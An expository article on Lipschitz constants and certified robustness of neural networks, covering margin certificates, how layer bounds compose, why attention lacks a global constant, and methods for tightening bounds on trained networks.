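# Composing Lipschitz and Certified Robustness Bounds Across Network Layers and Model Pipelines

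## What a robustness certificate says

A robustness certificate is a proof that, for one particular input, no change below a stated size can alter a machine-learning model's decision. Researchers developed such proofs mainly for image classifiers, which are far more sensitive to small changes than their accuracy on ordinary test images suggests. Many of the proofs rest on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a function can magnify a change in its input. A neural network is a chain of simple functions, and many working systems chain several networks together, so much of the subject concerns how to combine guarantees for the parts into a guarantee for the whole.

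### An image that changes its label

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted every pixel value in a photograph up or down by .007 on the input scale of GoogLeNet, the image classifier they were testing. That shift corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and a person cannot see the difference. A later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), describes GoogLeNet's label as changing from "panda" to "gibbon".

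Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had already named such inputs "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered randomly chosen photographs, again invisibly, until AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled every one an ostrich.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain how small changes to an input can have a large effect on the output. The model's score is a weighted sum of n input values. If the weights have average magnitude m, shifting each value by ε in the direction that raises the score increases it by ε·m·n. No value changes by more than ε, but the total increase can be large because n may be a hundred thousand or more and every shift raises the score.

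Random noise is a poor test because it almost never lines up like this. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits until the images were hardly readable, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes about a sixteenth of that size, chosen by optimisation, reduced the accuracy of the targeted networks to zero. Testing against known attacks is better, but a stronger attack might still succeed, and many proposed defences have failed for that reason. A certificate covers every change below the stated size, including those that nobody has tried.

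### Distance and the Lipschitz constant

A guarantee about small changes needs a way to measure them. An image is a list of numbers, one for each colour at each pixel, and a norm measures the length of such a list. The l2 norm of a change is its ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. The l-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single number, regardless of how many others change.

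The l-infinity and l2 distances between two images can differ widely. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each number is on a scale from 0 to 1 and shifts by 1/255, the l-infinity distance between the old and new images is about 0.004 and the l2 distance is about 1.5. If a single number moves from 0 to 1 and the rest stay the same, both distances are 1. A certificate therefore means little without knowing which norm it uses. Certificates based on Lipschitz constants usually use l2.

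The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the smallest number L for which

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′, where the double bars stand for the norm. The function f(x) = 3x has constant 3. Any larger number also satisfies the inequality and counts as an upper bound on the constant. For a real network, an upper bound is usually all that anyone can compute.

A global Lipschitz bound holds for all inputs, while a local bound holds only within a stated region, such as a ball around one image. For example, f(x) = x² has no global Lipschitz constant because its slope grows without limit, but between 0 and 1 its constant is 2. Local bounds can be much smaller than global ones, but the certifier has to compute them afresh around each input, and the resulting certificate cannot extend beyond the region where the bound holds.

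### The margin certificate

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Its decision jumps at the boundary between two classes, so no finite Lipschitz constant L can apply to the decision. The constant belongs to the score function, which changes continuously, as Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026). The margin at an input is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores.

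Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, give a short proof that turns the margin into a guaranteed distance. Suppose class c wins at input x with margin M, and someone changes the input by an amount of l2 length r. The list of scores moves by some list v, and the definition of L caps the length of v at L·r. What decides the outcome is the gap between c and a rival class j, which changes by v_c − v_j. Two entries in a list of length at most L·r can differ by at most √2·L·r, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In the worst case the winner falls by L·r/√2 while the rival rises by the same amount. They cannot both move by the full L·r, because the squares would then add up to more than the length allows. Every gap starts at M or more, so no rival can overtake c as long as √2·L·r stays below M. The decision cannot change within the distance

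M / (√2 · L).

This is a certified radius: a distance within which no change to the input can alter the model's decision, proved by computation.

The factor √2 is specific to the l2 norm. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove a general version that uses the same norm for inputs and scores. In that version, the factor for l-infinity is 2 because both scores can change by the full amount. A certifier can also avoid the factor. If the last layer computes each score as a weighted sum, the gap between two classes depends only on the difference between two rows of weights, and the certifier can separately bound how fast each gap changes. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this variant in their experiments.

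With a margin of 1.4 and L = 1, the certified radius is 1.4/1.414, or about 0.99, which is nearly enough to move one pixel value from one end of its scale to the other. With L = 100, the radius is 0.0099, or about two and a half steps out of 255 in a single pixel value. Suppose the true constant is 1 and 100 is the best upper bound a crude method could produce. The model and its behaviour under attack are the same whichever bound is used, but the crude bound makes the certified radius 99% smaller. A bound that is true but too large to rule anything out is called vacuous.

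Tsuzuku and colleagues found losses on this scale in a small image classifier with ordinary training. Their computed upper bound on L was about 40 times their estimate of the true global constant. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median successful attack needed a change of 0.97, about 80 times as large. They estimated the true constant by searching for steep gradients, which can miss the steepest, so the factor of 40 may somewhat overstate the looseness. Local constants would have helped little here, because their estimate of the global constant was only 13% above the local one. When they trained the network to keep its margins large relative to the computed bound, the factor of 40 fell to 1.42 and the median certified radius rose to 1.02.

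A large margin alone does not show that a classifier is robust. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both the margin and L by 100, so the radius does not change. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one photograph for two classifiers. For ResNet-56, a standard network, the margin starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built so that L is at most 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same photograph, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34.

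### Stable, correct, robust, certifiable

The formula does not use the true label, so a certified prediction is stable but not necessarily correct. If a model misclassifies a panda as a gibbon by a wide margin, the certificate guarantees that it will classify every nearby image as a gibbon too. Certifying correctness would require the true label at the time of use, which would make the classifier unnecessary.

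Brau and colleagues also distinguish being robust from being certifiable. A model trained on many altered images may be very hard to fool, yet there may be no way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because the distance from an input to the decision boundary has a simple formula, but its certified radii will be tiny if the margins are small.

Certified robust accuracy is the standard measure that combines accuracy and stability. It is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that the certifier certifies at a stated radius. This share is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under worst-case changes within that radius, because a certifier may miss inputs that are in fact safe. Attacks give an upper bound, since an input that an attack has broken is not robust. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods, describes the two bounds as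 approaching the same quantity from opposite sides.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report some of the best results for Lipschitz certificates:

| Test set | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified robust accuracy | l2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 36/255 |
| CIFAR-10, same model | 92.7% | 55.8% | 108/255 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, a thousand classes) | 57.0% | 41.2% | 36/255 |
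| ImageNet, model trained for a larger radius | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 |

The CIFAR-10 model was trained with extra, artificially generated images. These guarantees are real, but the radii are small. A radius of 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each by less than one step out of 255. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 image by one step, as in the panda example, has an l2 length of about 1.5, so even a certificate at radius 1 would not cover the change that made the classifier label the panda a gibbon.

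### Sound and complete

A certifier is sound if every guarantee it issues is true, and complete if it certifies every robust input. The margin certificate is sound whenever the value it uses for L is a valid upper bound. It is not complete, because it can't determine whether the decision changes beyond the certified radius. Li and colleagues note that a failure to certify can mean either that the input is not robust or only that the method is too loose. Complete methods exist, but the problem they solve is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. No known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

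Soundness also depends on the program that does the arithmetic. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found a bug in how a published margin-type certifier computes L. To exploit it, they trained an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits, with no special robustness, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. The two operations cancel, so the network's true sensitivity hardly changed, but the computed L was far too small. The certifier then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. Among the 10,000 test images, Tobler and colleagues found 8,682 that the certifier had certified as robust but that had adversarial examples within that radius.

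They had to craft the weights to get this result, so it does not discredit the figures that other researchers have published with the same tool. But someone supplying a model could obtain a false certificate on purpose. A second, cruder bug made the certifier accept, at every radius, any input whose scores were all equal and whose margin was therefore zero.

Even without bugs, power iteration, a common method for estimating a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an underestimate. An L that is too small can make the guarantee false, whereas one that is too large only shrinks the radius. Tobler and colleagues responded by writing a certifier that computes with exact fractions, and they proved its code correct with Dafny, a program-verification tool.

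### Where certificates come from

Most certificates come from three kinds of method. Lipschitz methods bound how much a network can magnify any change to its input, then apply the margin formula. Bound propagation works layer by layer to compute a region containing every output the network can produce from a given set of inputs, then checks that the same class has the highest score throughout that region. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and certifies the majority vote, with a guarantee that holds with a stated probability.

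The Lipschitz approach goes back to the paper that named adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues treated each layer of a network as an operator, found an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant, and observed that the product of these bounds is an upper bound for the whole network. They noted that small enough bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not show that any exist.

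## Multiplying Lipschitz constants layer by layer

The bound that Szegedy and colleagues proposed multiplies the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers. Most of these constants are easy to compute, but in networks with ordinary training, their product can grow very large with depth while the network's measured sensitivity hardly changes.

### The product rule

Suppose a function f has Lipschitz constant L_f, and a function g, which takes the output of f as its input, has constant L_g. For any two inputs x and x′, apply the definition to g and then to f:

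‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L_g · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

≤ L_g · L_f · ‖x − x′‖.

The chain therefore magnifies a change by at most L_g · L_f. Repeating the step for every further layer shows that the product of the layers' constants bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. The proof also works with upper bounds in place of the exact constants, but each layer's output must be measured in the same norm as the next layer's input. A certifier cannot multiply an l-infinity constant for one layer by an l2 constant for the next without converting one of them.

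The rule gives only an upper bound. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018) point out in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* that the product may exceed the network's smallest valid constant even when each layer's constant is as small as it can be. Computing the exact constant is rarely feasible. Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that it is NP-hard even for a network with two linear layers and a ReLU between them.

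### Constants of common layers

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a fixed bias vector. Subtracting the outputs for two inputs cancels the bias, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which W can multiply a vector's length. In the l2 norm, this is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of W. In the l-infinity norm, it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. In the l1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes in each coordinate, it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any column. A layer that computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ has constant 5 in l2, 7 in l-infinity and 4 in l1.

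Convolutional layers, the main component of many image classifiers, slide small filters across an image. This operation is also linear, so it can be written as a matrix, but the matrix is enormous. For the l1 and l-infinity norms, a certifier can avoid building it by summing the absolute values of the filter coefficients. The l2 norm is harder to compute. Some earlier work arranged the coefficients in a much smaller matrix and took its spectral norm, but Gouk and colleagues found that this was very different from the layer's true l2 norm on randomly chosen filters. A valid shortcut is to run power iteration without building the full matrix, by repeatedly passing a vector forward through the layer and the result backward. Deep-learning software already contains both operations because training uses them. Stopping the iteration early still gives an underestimate.

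Activation functions act on each number separately, so the Lipschitz constant of each one is its steepest slope. For ReLU and tanh, this is 1. Certifiers often use 1 for the sigmoid too, although its steepest slope is 1/4. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, reaches a slope of about 1.13. Squared ReLU has no finite constant because its slope grows without bound. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of an image, has constant 1 if the windows do not overlap. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add to 1. Gouk and colleagues used a constant of 1 for it, but *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the exact value is 1/2 in every lp norm, including l1, l2 and l-infinity.

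### Networks with branches

Many networks are not simple chains. A residual block, for example, passes its input through a few layers and then adds the original input to the result. When two functions f and g receive the same input and the network adds their outputs, the triangle inequality gives

‖(f + g)(x) − (f + g)(x′)‖ ≤ (L_f + L_g) · ‖x − x′‖.

When the outputs of parallel paths are summed, the sum of their Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole. The skip connection in a residual block copies the input, so it has constant 1. If the block's inner layers have constant L, the block has a constant of at most 1 + L.

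This bound may be exact or far too large, depending on what the inner layers compute. If they copy the input, the block outputs 2x and its Lipschitz constant is 2. If they compute −x, the output is always zero, but the bound is still 2. A chain of 50 residual blocks with L = 1 has a bound of 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, even though the inner layers of each block don't magnify differences between inputs.

AutoLip, an algorithm by Scaman and Virmaux, applies both rules to any network that software can break down into elementary operations. It starts with the value 1 at the input and works forward. At each operation it takes every incoming path, multiplies that path's running bound by the operation's steepest slope with respect to it, and adds the results. Scaman and Virmaux illustrate this with the function

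ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − ω sin x|,

where ω is a positive constant. Halving x gives a bound of 1/2. The function ln(1 + eᵘ) has a slope of at most 1, so the left-hand term keeps the bound of 1/2. Inside the absolute value the two paths contribute 1/2 and ω, and taking the absolute value does not increase their sum. The total is 1 + ω, which happens to be the exact constant. On a plain chain of linear layers with activations of constant 1, AutoLip gives the product of the spectral norms.

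The algorithm treats fixed weights as constants, which matters for multiplication. The slope of a product with respect to one factor equals the other factor, so the slope is constant when that other factor is a fixed weight. If both factors depend on the network's input, the slope can grow without limit.

### Why attention has no finite constant

Both factors depend on the input in self-attention, the central operation of the transformer. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Self-attention applies a linear map to all the vectors and replaces each vector with a weighted average of the results. To find the weights for one token, it multiplies the original vectors by other learned matrices, takes the dot product of that token's vector with each vector in the sequence, and applies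 softmax to these products. Softmax is Lipschitz, but its inputs are products of pairs of token vectors.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product attention has no finite global constant in any lp norm. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Let the weight of token j in the average for token i be proportional to e^(a·xᵢ·xⱼ), where a is a nonzero learned number. If xᵢ = 0, every dot product is zero and the N tokens all receive weight 1/N. Moving xᵢ slightly away from zero shifts weight towards tokens on one side. The output for token i then changes at the rate

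a · (variance of the tokens) + 1/N.

The rate is unbounded because the variance is unbounded. With a = 1 and three tokens at 0, 10 and −10, the rate is 67. Moving the outer tokens to 100 and −100 raises it to 6,667.

A bounded set of inputs restores a finite constant, since the slope of a smooth function has a maximum on any closed, bounded region. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out an explicit bound for one attention head (a single set of attention weights) when no token vector is longer than R:

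√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² · R⁴ · (4n + 1) + n).

Here n is the number of tokens, V is the matrix applied to the averaged vectors, A combines the matrices used in the dot products, and double bars denote the spectral norm. The bound grows with the square root of n and, for large R, with the square of R.

In practice, R usually comes from a normalisation layer, which rescales each token vector to a size that depends only on learned weights. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats the need for bounded inputs as a minor restriction, because a model's set of possible inputs is finite. A finite bound therefore exists, but it may be too large to be useful. Castin and colleagues measured typical token vector lengths of 15.5 and 21.5 in two versions of the language model BERT. With R = 15.5, a text of 100 tokens and both matrix norms equal to 1, their formula gives a bound of about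 8,300 for one head. Multiplying that bound across twelve layers would give about 10⁴⁷. A text 100 times longer would multiply each layer's bound by 10.

Normalisation also makes the product larger. Dividing a vector by its length has a very steep slope near zero, where a tiny change can reverse the direction of the result. Implementations usually add a small number to the divisor to keep the slope finite. If that number is 0.00001 and is added under the square root, as is common, the slope at zero is still about 316.

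Castin and colleagues measured local Lipschitz constants for BERT's attention layers on extracts of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland*. The constants grew roughly with the fourth root of the length, more slowly than the square-root growth that the formula allows. Inputs built to be difficult did produce square-root growth. GPT-2's constants sometimes grew faster than the square root, apparently because longer inputs also had larger token vectors after normalisation. A certificate has to cover the difficult inputs, so it cannot use the rate measured on ordinary text.

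Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a distance between tokens and made two of the learned matrices equal, which gives attention a finite Lipschitz constant for every fixed text length. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) instead derives a local bound, rather than a global one, for each attention block from the attention weights at a given input.

### When the product is exact

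For networks without attention, the Lipschitz constants used for each layer are usually exact or nearly so, and the bound is loose because they are multiplied. The product is tight only if the output that each layer stretches most points exactly along the input direction that the next layer stretches most. Otherwise, the next layer stretches that output by less than its Lipschitz constant.

Two small layers are enough to see the effect. Let W₁ = diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and let W₂ = diag(0.5, 2), which does the opposite. Put a ReLU between them. Each matrix has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But the coordinate that one layer doubles is the coordinate that the other halves, and the whole block computes

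(ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)).

Its true constant is 1. Feeding the output into another identical block leaves it unchanged, so a chain of n blocks still has constant 1, while the product bound is 4ⁿ. For ten blocks the product bound is 1,048,576, which would reduce a certified radius of 0.99 under the true constant to less than one millionth.

Scaman and Virmaux derive the general condition from the chain rule. Near almost any input, a ReLU network behaves like a linear map, the product of its weight matrices with a diagonal matrix between each consecutive pair. Each diagonal entry is 1 if the ReLU passes that neuron's value on and 0 if it sets the value to zero. The network's Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm of this product over all inputs. It can equal the product of the separate norms only if, for some input, the diagonal matrices align each layer's most stretched output with the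 direction the next layer stretches most. ReLUs have a limited ability to produce this alignment because they can only set some entries to zero.

The diagonal matrices can also break the chain completely. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give the example

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

Each layer has one input and one output, so the layers' directions of greatest stretch cannot be misaligned. The product bound is 10⁶, but the true constant is 0, because y is never negative, so −1000y is never positive and z is always zero. Each ReLU reaches its maximum slope for some input, but no single x puts both at their maximum slope.

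### What the product leaves out

Kuang and colleagues use this pair to illustrate dead neurons, one of the four causes of looseness they analyse. A dead neuron's input always falls where its activation is flat, so its output does not vary with the data, but the product still counts its weights in full. Finding dead neurons requires knowing which values can reach them. In another of their examples, a neuron with a weight of one million responds only when the preceding neuron's value falls within a certain interval. Whether the true constant is enormous or zero depends on whether that value ever enters the interval, which cannot be determined from spectral norms.

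The product bound does not depend on the biases either, because they do not affect each layer's own constant. But biases determine where each neuron is steep, and so whether the slopes of several neurons add up or cancel. Consider a network that computes sin(x) + sin(x + b). Both of its weight matrices have spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2 for any b. If b = 0, the output is 2 sin x and the bound is exact. If b = π, the two terms cancel everywhere and the true constant is 0. Kuang and colleagues prove a similar result for ReLU and tanh. They construct networks with d hidden neurons whose product bound grows in proportion to d, while changing only the biases can move the true constant from zero to a value of the same order. The problem arises only when a second linear layer combines the neurons. For a single linear layer followed by an activation, the bound is exact for almost any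 weights and biases.

Some of the excess comes from how the network's weights are scaled, not from the function it computes. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so one can divide all the weights and the bias entering a neuron by λ and multiply the weights leaving it by λ without changing the network's function. This does change the spectral norms, and a large enough λ makes their product arbitrarily large, provided that some neuron has a nonzero outgoing weight and the other layers are not zero. (Rescaling whole layers, as Tobler and colleagues did to exploit a certifier's bug, leaves a correctly computed product unchanged.) In the diagonal example above, halving the weights into the first hidden neuron and doubling those into the second, with the opposite changes to their outgoing weights, turns both matrices into the identity and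 reduces the product bound from 4 to 1. Searching for good rescalings can tighten the bounds of real networks too.

Rescaling cannot remove all the excess, because a matrix may stretch directions that do not line up with individual neurons. Suppose one layer stretches a diagonal direction tenfold and leaves the perpendicular directions alone, and the next layer reverses this. Together they leave every input unchanged, but their norms are 10 and 1, so the product bound is 10. Kuang and colleagues study this in a simplified network that has no activations and whose matrices multiply to the identity. The product bound then equals the true value of 1 exactly when every matrix has condition number 1, meaning that it stretches all directions equally. Orthogonal layers avoid the problem because they preserve all lengths.

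The simplified network also suggests why training can tighten the bound. Large networks can usually represent almost the same function with many different sets of weights, and a penalty on the product favours sets with a tighter bound. This fits the result of Tsuzuku and colleagues, whose training removed most of the overestimate. How loose the bound is therefore depends on the weights and not just on the network's depth.

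### How fast the excess grows with depth

Scaman and Virmaux calculated how much the product overestimates in an idealised case. They assumed that each matrix stretches one direction far more than any other, that the layers are very wide, and that the leading directions of successive layers are independent and random. Let u be the direction of one layer's most stretched output and v the direction that the next layer stretches most, both of length 1. A ReLU can keep or remove each entry of u. The overlap between what remains and v is largest in size when the ReLU keeps only the entries for which uᵢvᵢ is positive, or only those for which it is negative. For random directions in a wide layer, the sum of |uᵢvᵢ| over all entries approaches 2/π, and the positive terms make up half of it, so the largest possible overlap is 1/π, or about 0.32.

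Each activation layer then reduces the bound by a factor of π. A network with K linear layers has K − 1 activation layers between them, so the plain product is too large by a factor of at least about π^(K−1), or 97 for five linear layers. The true excess could be greater, because the calculation assumes the worst set of active neurons at every ReLU layer, and perhaps no input produces that combination. The excess could also be smaller in a trained network, because training adjusts neighbouring layers together, so their directions are not independent, and because a matrix may have several singular values of similar size.

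Scaman and Virmaux also trained small networks for which they could check the answer. The networks had two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, and a fine grid over the inputs gave a close estimate of the true constant. The last two columns below compare the measured excess with the idealised one:

| Linear layers | Product bound | Grid estimate | Measured excess | π^(K−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5 | 31 |
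| 5 | 134.4 | 7.10 | 19 | 97 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 6.51 | 45 | 961 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 | 29,809 |

From four layers to ten, the estimated constant rose by a factor of 2.6 and the product bound by a factor of 583. The excess is roughly a factor of 2 per activation layer, which is well below π but still exponential in depth. Scaman and Virmaux's algorithm SeqLip, which accounts for some of the misalignment, removed part of this excess. For AlexNet, which has far more neurons per layer, the product was 3.62 × 10⁷. A grid search is impossible for a network that size, so they left open how much of that figure reflects real sensitivity.

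### Measurements on larger networks

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the product with a lower bound that they could compute for large models. At each training example, they computed the spectral norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input. The largest of these norms is a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, because the constant must be at least as large as this norm at any point.

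They tested this on a small ReLU classifier with two inputs and three classes. The training points gave a lower bound of 135.8, and one million points spread over the whole input square raised it to 144.2. The product bound was 389.1, about 2.7 times the larger lower bound. The training points alone came within 6% of that larger bound. Khromov and Singh explain that the network's output changes fastest near the boundaries between classes, and some training examples lie close to those boundaries.

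For ResNet50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers, Khromov and Singh found, by contrast, a gap of about 40 orders of magnitude between the lower bound and the product, using 200,000 ImageNet photographs. The product was already around 10²⁷ before training began, which they attribute to exponential growth with depth. To check whether they had missed the steep places, they took the 1,000 images where the smaller ResNet18 had the steepest slopes and blended them into a million new images. The slopes at these blends were higher, but by less than a factor of two.

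Some of the 40 orders of magnitude may not be looseness. The product bounds the slope for every possible array of pixel values, including those that resemble no photograph, while the samples all lay near real images. The true global constant may be much larger than the slopes Khromov and Singh saw. This makes little difference for certifying photographs, because a certifier that uses the product has to divide by the whole product.

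Measurements on transformers are more recent and more extreme. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained 145-million-parameter language models whose composed bound was finite by construction. They limited the spectral norm of each weight matrix (rescaled for the layer's width), removed layer normalisation, and replaced the usual sum in each residual block with a weighted average. To bound attention, they calculated how large the token vectors could become at each layer. They then combined the layers' bounds by multiplication and addition. Their bound measures distance as the largest root-mean-square size of any token's change, rather than as plain l2.

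With the tightest limits, the bound was 10 and the model predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model of the same size. Looser limits on the weights let the constrained model match the ordinary model's score, but the composed bound rose to 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to be useful for any conceivable margin. Newhouse and colleagues suspect that the true Lipschitz constant is far smaller. Across 393,000 tokens of text, the largest activation in the constrained model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. This evidence is indirect, since small activations can still change quickly, and they did not report a sampled lower bound to compare with the 10²⁶⁴.

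### Why a sampled estimate certifies nothing

The margin certificate requires an upper bound, and sampling can only give a lower one, so a sampled value cannot replace the layer product even when the product is 10⁴⁰ times the slopes anyone has found. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies language models with heavily compressed weights, calls the layer product significantly loose and relies on a sampled estimate as the more practical measure. Such an estimate is reasonable for comparing how smooth two models are.

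Sampling can badly underestimate a Lipschitz constant, even for a function of one variable. Suppose f rises steadily from 0 to 1 between x = 0.5 and x = 0.501 and is flat everywhere else. Its Lipschitz constant is 1,000. If we measure the slope at 100 random points between 0 and 1, there is about a 90% chance that all of them miss the ramp and the estimate is zero. Steep regions can be even easier to miss in the thousands of dimensions of an image, and an attacker looks for them deliberately.

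Errors of this kind also appear in real networks. In the ten-layer network that Scaman and Virmaux checked by grid search, the steepest slope on the grid was 17.1. The steepest slope at any training point was 10.04, and simulated annealing, a randomised search for the maximum, found only 5.77. A radius based on the search result would have been about three times too large. Sampling can work well, as Khromov and Singh found in their small classifier, where the agreement was closer, but they could confirm this only because the classifier's two-dimensional input space was small enough to cover densely.

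When Khromov and Singh added adversarial examples to their samples for one set of networks, the lower bound barely moved. This makes a large undetected slope near the data less likely but doesn't rule one out. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) trains a network towards a target Lipschitz constant, measures the stretching between sampled pairs of points, and states that a radius computed from the target constant is not certified. It therefore reports all its robustness results as empirical.

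A sampled lower bound limits how far any method can tighten the product. No valid upper bound for the small classifier can be below 144.2, so the product of 389.1 can be reduced by a factor of at most 2.7. For ResNet50, the sampled lower bound allows an improvement of up to 40 orders of magnitude.

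## Tighter bounds for a network that is already trained

The product of spectral norms tracks only the maximum length a change can have after each layer. It ignores the direction of the change and which neurons it affects. Several methods keep more of this information and so find a smaller valid bound for the same weights, but they usually take longer as they keep more.

### Rescaling the neurons between layers

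The cheapest improvement still passes one number forward, but it first chooses the units in which to measure each neuron. Take a network with three weight matrices, and let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices with one positive entry for each hidden neuron. Kuang and colleagues show that

‖W₃D₂⁻¹‖ · ‖D₂W₂D₁⁻¹‖ · ‖D₁W₁‖

is a valid Lipschitz bound for every choice of D₁ and D₂. Near almost any input the network acts as the matrix product W₃S₂W₂S₁W₁, where the diagonal matrices S₁ and S₂ hold the slopes of the activations. Diagonal matrices can swap places, so S₁ equals D₁⁻¹S₁D₁, and the same goes for S₂. Substituting these and taking the norm of each factor gives the formula, because no slope exceeds 1. The argument covers tanh as well as ReLU, although only with ReLU can one also write the new scales into the weights without changing the network's function.

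In the earlier diagonal example, where W₁ = diag(2, 0.5) and W₂ = diag(0.5, 2), choosing D = diag(0.5, 2) lowers the bound from 4 to 1, the true Lipschitz constant. For a chain of n such blocks, the bound falls from 4ⁿ to 1.

For a real network, an optimiser has to search for good scales. Kuang and colleagues tried this on a ReLU network with three weight matrices and 100 neurons in each hidden layer, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. The plain product was 26.78. Searching over the 200 scales reduced it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a more elaborate method, gave a bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Rescaling achieved 54% of ECLipsE's reduction in about a ninth of the time. Certified radii are inversely proportional to the bound, so they would be 22% larger with rescaling and 50% larger with ECLipsE.

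Every set of scales gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any point and the certificate will still hold, as long as the norms are accurate. Kuang and colleagues report that the gap between rescaling and the more elaborate methods almost disappears in some other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

### SeqLip: bounding layers in pairs

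Rescaling still uses the worst case for each matrix separately. Scaman and Virmaux's SeqLip algorithm also accounts for how well the stretching directions of neighbouring layers can line up. It lets each activation slope take any value from 0 to 1, whether or not any input produces it. For a network with two weight matrices, the bound is the largest value of ‖W₂SW₁‖ over all diagonal matrices S with entries in that range. In the diagonal example, W₂SW₁ equals S, so SeqLip gives 1 without rescaling.

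In a deeper network there are too many combinations of slopes to search together, so SeqLip divides the problem at each weight matrix. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as W = UΣVᵀ: a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, then another rotation or reflection. SeqLip gives half of each inner matrix's stretch, in the form of the square root of Σ, to the activation layer before it and half to the one after. Its bound is the product, over all activation layers, of

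max over S of ‖Σ̃ₖ₊₁ Vₖ₊₁ᵀ S Uₖ Σ̃ₖ‖,

where Σ̃ is the square root of Σ for an inner matrix and the whole of Σ for the first and last. The result can never exceed the plain product, because the two square roots multiply back to the original norm. But each factor has its own worst case. If the change that is worst for one pair of layers cannot also be worst for the next pair, SeqLip does not benefit from it.

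The bound is valid only if the algorithm finds the true maximum for every layer. With ReLU, it is enough to check slopes of 0 and 1, which gives about a million patterns for a layer of 20 neurons. Scaman and Virmaux checked all patterns up to that size and used gradient ascent for larger layers. Where they could compute the exact maximum, gradient ascent was within 1% of it. They also kept only the 200 leading singular vectors of very large matrices.

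But gradient ascent can stop short of the maximum. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the result may then be lower than the true Lipschitz constant. For large networks, SeqLip therefore gives an estimate that cannot be used for a certificate.

### LipSDP: using the slopes of the activations

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed LipSDP, which gives valid bounds by making fuller use of the activations' slopes. It assumes that every activation s is slope-restricted: for any two inputs p and q,

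α ≤ (s(q) − s(p)) / (q − p) ≤ β.

For ReLU and tanh, α is 0 and β is 1. The product bound uses only the fact that slopes are at most 1 in absolute value. LipSDP also uses the lower limit of 0, which means the activation never decreases.

Kuang and colleagues illustrate the difference with the function s(ax) − s(bx), where a > b > 0. Its slope is a·s′(ax) − b·s′(bx). If s could have any slope from −1 to 1, this could be as large as a + b. If s never decreases, s′ is between 0 and 1, so the function's slope is between −b and a. Since b < a, the Lipschitz constant is at most a.

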